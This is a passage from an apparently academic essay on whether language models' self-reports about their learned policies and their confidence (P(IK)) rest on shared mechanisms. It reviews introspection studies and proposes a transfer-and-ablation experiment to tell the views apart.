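The vectors did not transfer, which is what should happen if models describe themselves accurately. A model with the risk vector has learned to gamble, not to write insecure code, so it would be wrong if it described its code as insecure. Each vector presumably encodes its own policy, but the model could still use a single mechanism to describe either one.

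### Where preferences sit when reports become accurate

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) tests more directly what policy reports depend on. It uses open-weight Qwen3 models to repeat Plunkett and colleagues' comparison between the weights behind a model's choices for imaginary characters and the weights the model reports.

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. In an early saved version, the weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. In a later version, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The smaller models also learned to choose well but never learned to report their weights accurately.

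Atkinson and colleagues then removed the adapter from the network's layers in sequence to find where the preferences were. In the later version, the preferences were five or six layers earlier in the 64-layer network. The researchers suspect that a model can describe its preferences only if they are early enough for the layers that put information into words to use them.

They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. The model couldn't report its weights accurately when they trained all its layers, but it became much better at this when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers brought no such improvement, so the benefit didn't come from training fewer parameters. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of the two saved versions, because the researchers controlled where the model could store the preferences.

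They also asked whether choices and reports depend on the same parts of the adapter. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character, with one adapter on top of the early version of the model and the other on top of the later version. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, and measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

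To check these estimates, they kept only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and tested it on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect, which confirmed that their reports and choices shared more of the learned weights.

But all the accurate reporters were built on the later version, so some other difference between the versions could be responsible. When Atkinson and colleagues compared 100 characters within the early version alone, similarity correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.20), and the margin of error extended almost to zero. The two groups' scores also overlapped, so the method can't reliably pick out a single accurate model. In a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, accurate reports were again associated with early preferences, but without the long delay.

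This is still the best evidence that a policy report can draw on the same learned information as the behaviour it describes. Lindsey's account of known entities suggests that confidence reports, by contrast, rest on a judgement ("I know this") that is separate from the retrieval of the fact. If both findings hold more widely, policy reports are more closely tied to what they describe than confidence reports are. But the findings come from different models and methods, and nobody has yet applied Atkinson and colleagues' comparison to P(IK).

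### Hints from injected concepts

Studies of another kind of self-report give some idea of how much the mechanisms behind such reports might overlap. Lindsey added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the activations of Claude models. In one test, he told the model that he might do this and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

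In another test, Lindsey forced the model to output an unrelated word and then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually called the word an accident, but less often when he had added the matching concept to its earlier activations. The first test worked best when he added vectors about two thirds of the way through the network, and the second when he added them slightly past the middle. Lindsey concludes that models have several introspective mechanisms, and he thinks the simplest explanation is a set of narrow circuits, one for each ability. If two such similar tests rely on different circuits, P(IK) and policy reports may well too.

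*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides weak evidence that the two kinds of report may share some information. Gemma 3 27B detected some injected concepts much more often than others. The direction that separated the two groups promoted words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. The paper suggests that this direction represents something like confidence. When the researchers changed the easily detected concepts' values along it to one typical of undetected concepts, the detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%.

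A signal of confidence might therefore affect reports unrelated to right answers. But the label "confidence" is based on a few words, and swapping everything except this direction lowered detection almost as much, to 44.4%. The next step would be to change the direction while the model answers trivia questions and see whether its P(IK) changes.

### Does training in one skill improve the other?

If P(IK) and policy reports share a mechanism, training a model to give one might improve the other. None of the studies discussed here tests this directly, by training a model to report its confidence and then asking about its policies, or the reverse.

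The closest work is probably *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026). Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are, and Geiping trained models to report comparable facts about their own workings. He mainly used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. After training, a model could often identify which expert its router had ranked highest for a particular word. Some of the models have 256 experts in each layer, so a random guess would almost never be right.

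Other models learned to report the uncertainty of their next-token predictions, but none learned to report the leading expert's share of the routing weight. Geiping also gave the model trained on routing a broad test of situational awareness. The model did slightly better on questions about introspection and less often claimed human attributes such as having a body. Its scores for honesty and truthfulness hardly changed. Learning one precise kind of self-report thus had little effect on others, but Geiping didn't test P(IK) on trivia or reports of a learned policy.

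Binder and colleagues' self-prediction training didn't consistently improve other tests of self-knowledge either, and Blandfort and Pawar's training brought narrow gains. These results count somewhat against one general ability, but a failure to transfer doesn't prove that two reports have separate mechanisms. Fine-tuning may only teach the model to use information it already has for one form of question, even if the same information could be available for others.

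Details of the training can also prevent transfer. Lin and colleagues' GPT-3 seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in its training examples. A model that learned P(IK) from easy questions, with labels mostly above 50%, might be unable to report that it gambles 10% of the time, even if it knew this.

Successful transfer would be ambiguous too. A model trained on P(IK) might learn to use percentages sensibly, or learn that "you" in a question refers to itself. Either could improve its policy reports, even if the two kinds of report drew on entirely different sources of information.

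### An experiment that would separate the views

A test would have to measure both kinds of report in the same models, control for these general lessons and then examine the models' internals. The design below is a proposal, and its results are hypothetical.

The experimenter starts with a large open-weight model and fine-tunes nine copies on choices between lotteries. The risky option is the right response in 10% of the first copy's training examples, 20% of the second's, and so on up to 90%. The experimenter picks the risky examples at random, so that the stakes don't predict them. Repeating this with five random starting points gives 45 models.

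Training may not produce the intended rate of risky choices, so the next step is to measure each model's actual rate on 500 new lotteries. At a rate of 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. Each model then answers the question "On what percentage of choices like these do you take the risky option?"

Asking a model for a rate is more demanding than asking it for a word. A vector that promotes words about risk could make a model say "risky", but it is less clear how it would make one model say 70% and another 90%. As a simple baseline, a model that always says 50% will be wrong by 22 points on average if the models hit their target rates.

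For P(IK), each model estimates, as a percentage, its chance of answering each of 1,000 trivia questions correctly. The experimenter then samples 30 answers to each question, as Kadavath and colleagues did. Learning to gamble shouldn't affect these forecasts much. If the models that gamble most give higher percentages than the cautious models but get no more questions right, the fine-tuning has made them bolder in general, and the analysis has to allow for that.

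The next step is to train copies of the model. One set learns P(IK) from its own record on other trivia questions. Another learns to report how often it follows policies unrelated to lotteries, such as recommending the cheaper of two products. The training data must exclude lottery rates, because otherwise the model could memorise the answer to the test.

Each set has a control group that does the same training with another model's record and answers questions about that model. The control group gets the same practice with percentages and the same topics, but learns nothing about itself. Transfer is the difference:

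transfer = improvement after training on own record − improvement after training on another model's record

Suppose the average error of the policy reports is 20 points, and it falls to 11 if a model learns its own P(IK) but to 17 if it learns another model's. The transfer is the difference between the two reductions, 9 − 3 = 6 points. The experimenter would also calculate transfer from policy training to P(IK), using the AUROC of P(IK) after policy training. All the real rates would have to be measured again after training, because Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to describe its behaviour can change the behaviour.

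The last step is ablation, which means disabling parts of a network to see what they do. The experimenter uses a method like Atkinson and colleagues' to find the features that contribute most to each report, then replaces their activations with an average value. As a control, the experimenter also disables an equal number of random features to see how much damage to expect from any interference.

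The experimenter must compare each report with the model's behaviour after the ablation, not before. If disabling some features lowers a model's rate of gambling from 90% to 50%, and the rate it reports also falls to 50%, the report is still accurate. Disabling the features changed the policy but left the model able to report it.

| Test | One ability | Two abilities | No privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
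| Train one report, test the other | Transfer in both directions | Little or no transfer | Training on another model's record helps as much |
| Disable the features behind one report | Both reports get worse | Only that report gets worse | Predictions about other models get worse too |
| Give an outside model the same records | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | The outside model does as well |

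Suppose the policy reports have an average error of 10 points and P(IK) has an AUROC of 0.80. Disabling the features behind the policy reports raises their error to 21 points, about as bad as always saying 50%, but lowers the AUROC only to 0.79. Disabling the features behind P(IK) lowers the AUROC to 0.60 but raises the policy error only to 11 points. This would be strong evidence for two abilities. As with Models D and E, a single ability couldn't explain this pattern, even if one task were harder than the other.

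A defender of the one-ability view could reasonably reply that P(IK) requires a judgement about what is true, and a policy report doesn't. Disabling the features that represent who the third president was should therefore damage only P(IK), whichever view is correct. So, as with Model E, the experimenter should also ask the model to predict which answer it will give. If it can still predict that it will say "Jefferson" but can no longer judge its chance of being right, the ablation has removed its judgement of the answer but left its knowledge of its own output intact.

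The model would probably use some features for both reports and others for only one. Some overlap is inevitable because both reports are percentages. A fair comparison would therefore include a question that has nothing to do with the model, such as how often it rains in Bergen in October. Only features used for both self-reports but not for the rain question would support a shared form of self-knowledge.

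The ablation could also miss a shared mechanism if the network has a second route to the same information. The experiment would need large enough models. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model could describe its risk preference in one word, but in Atkinson and colleagues' main comparison only the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to give accurate numbers. An experiment with small models might therefore produce no accurate policy reports to analyse.
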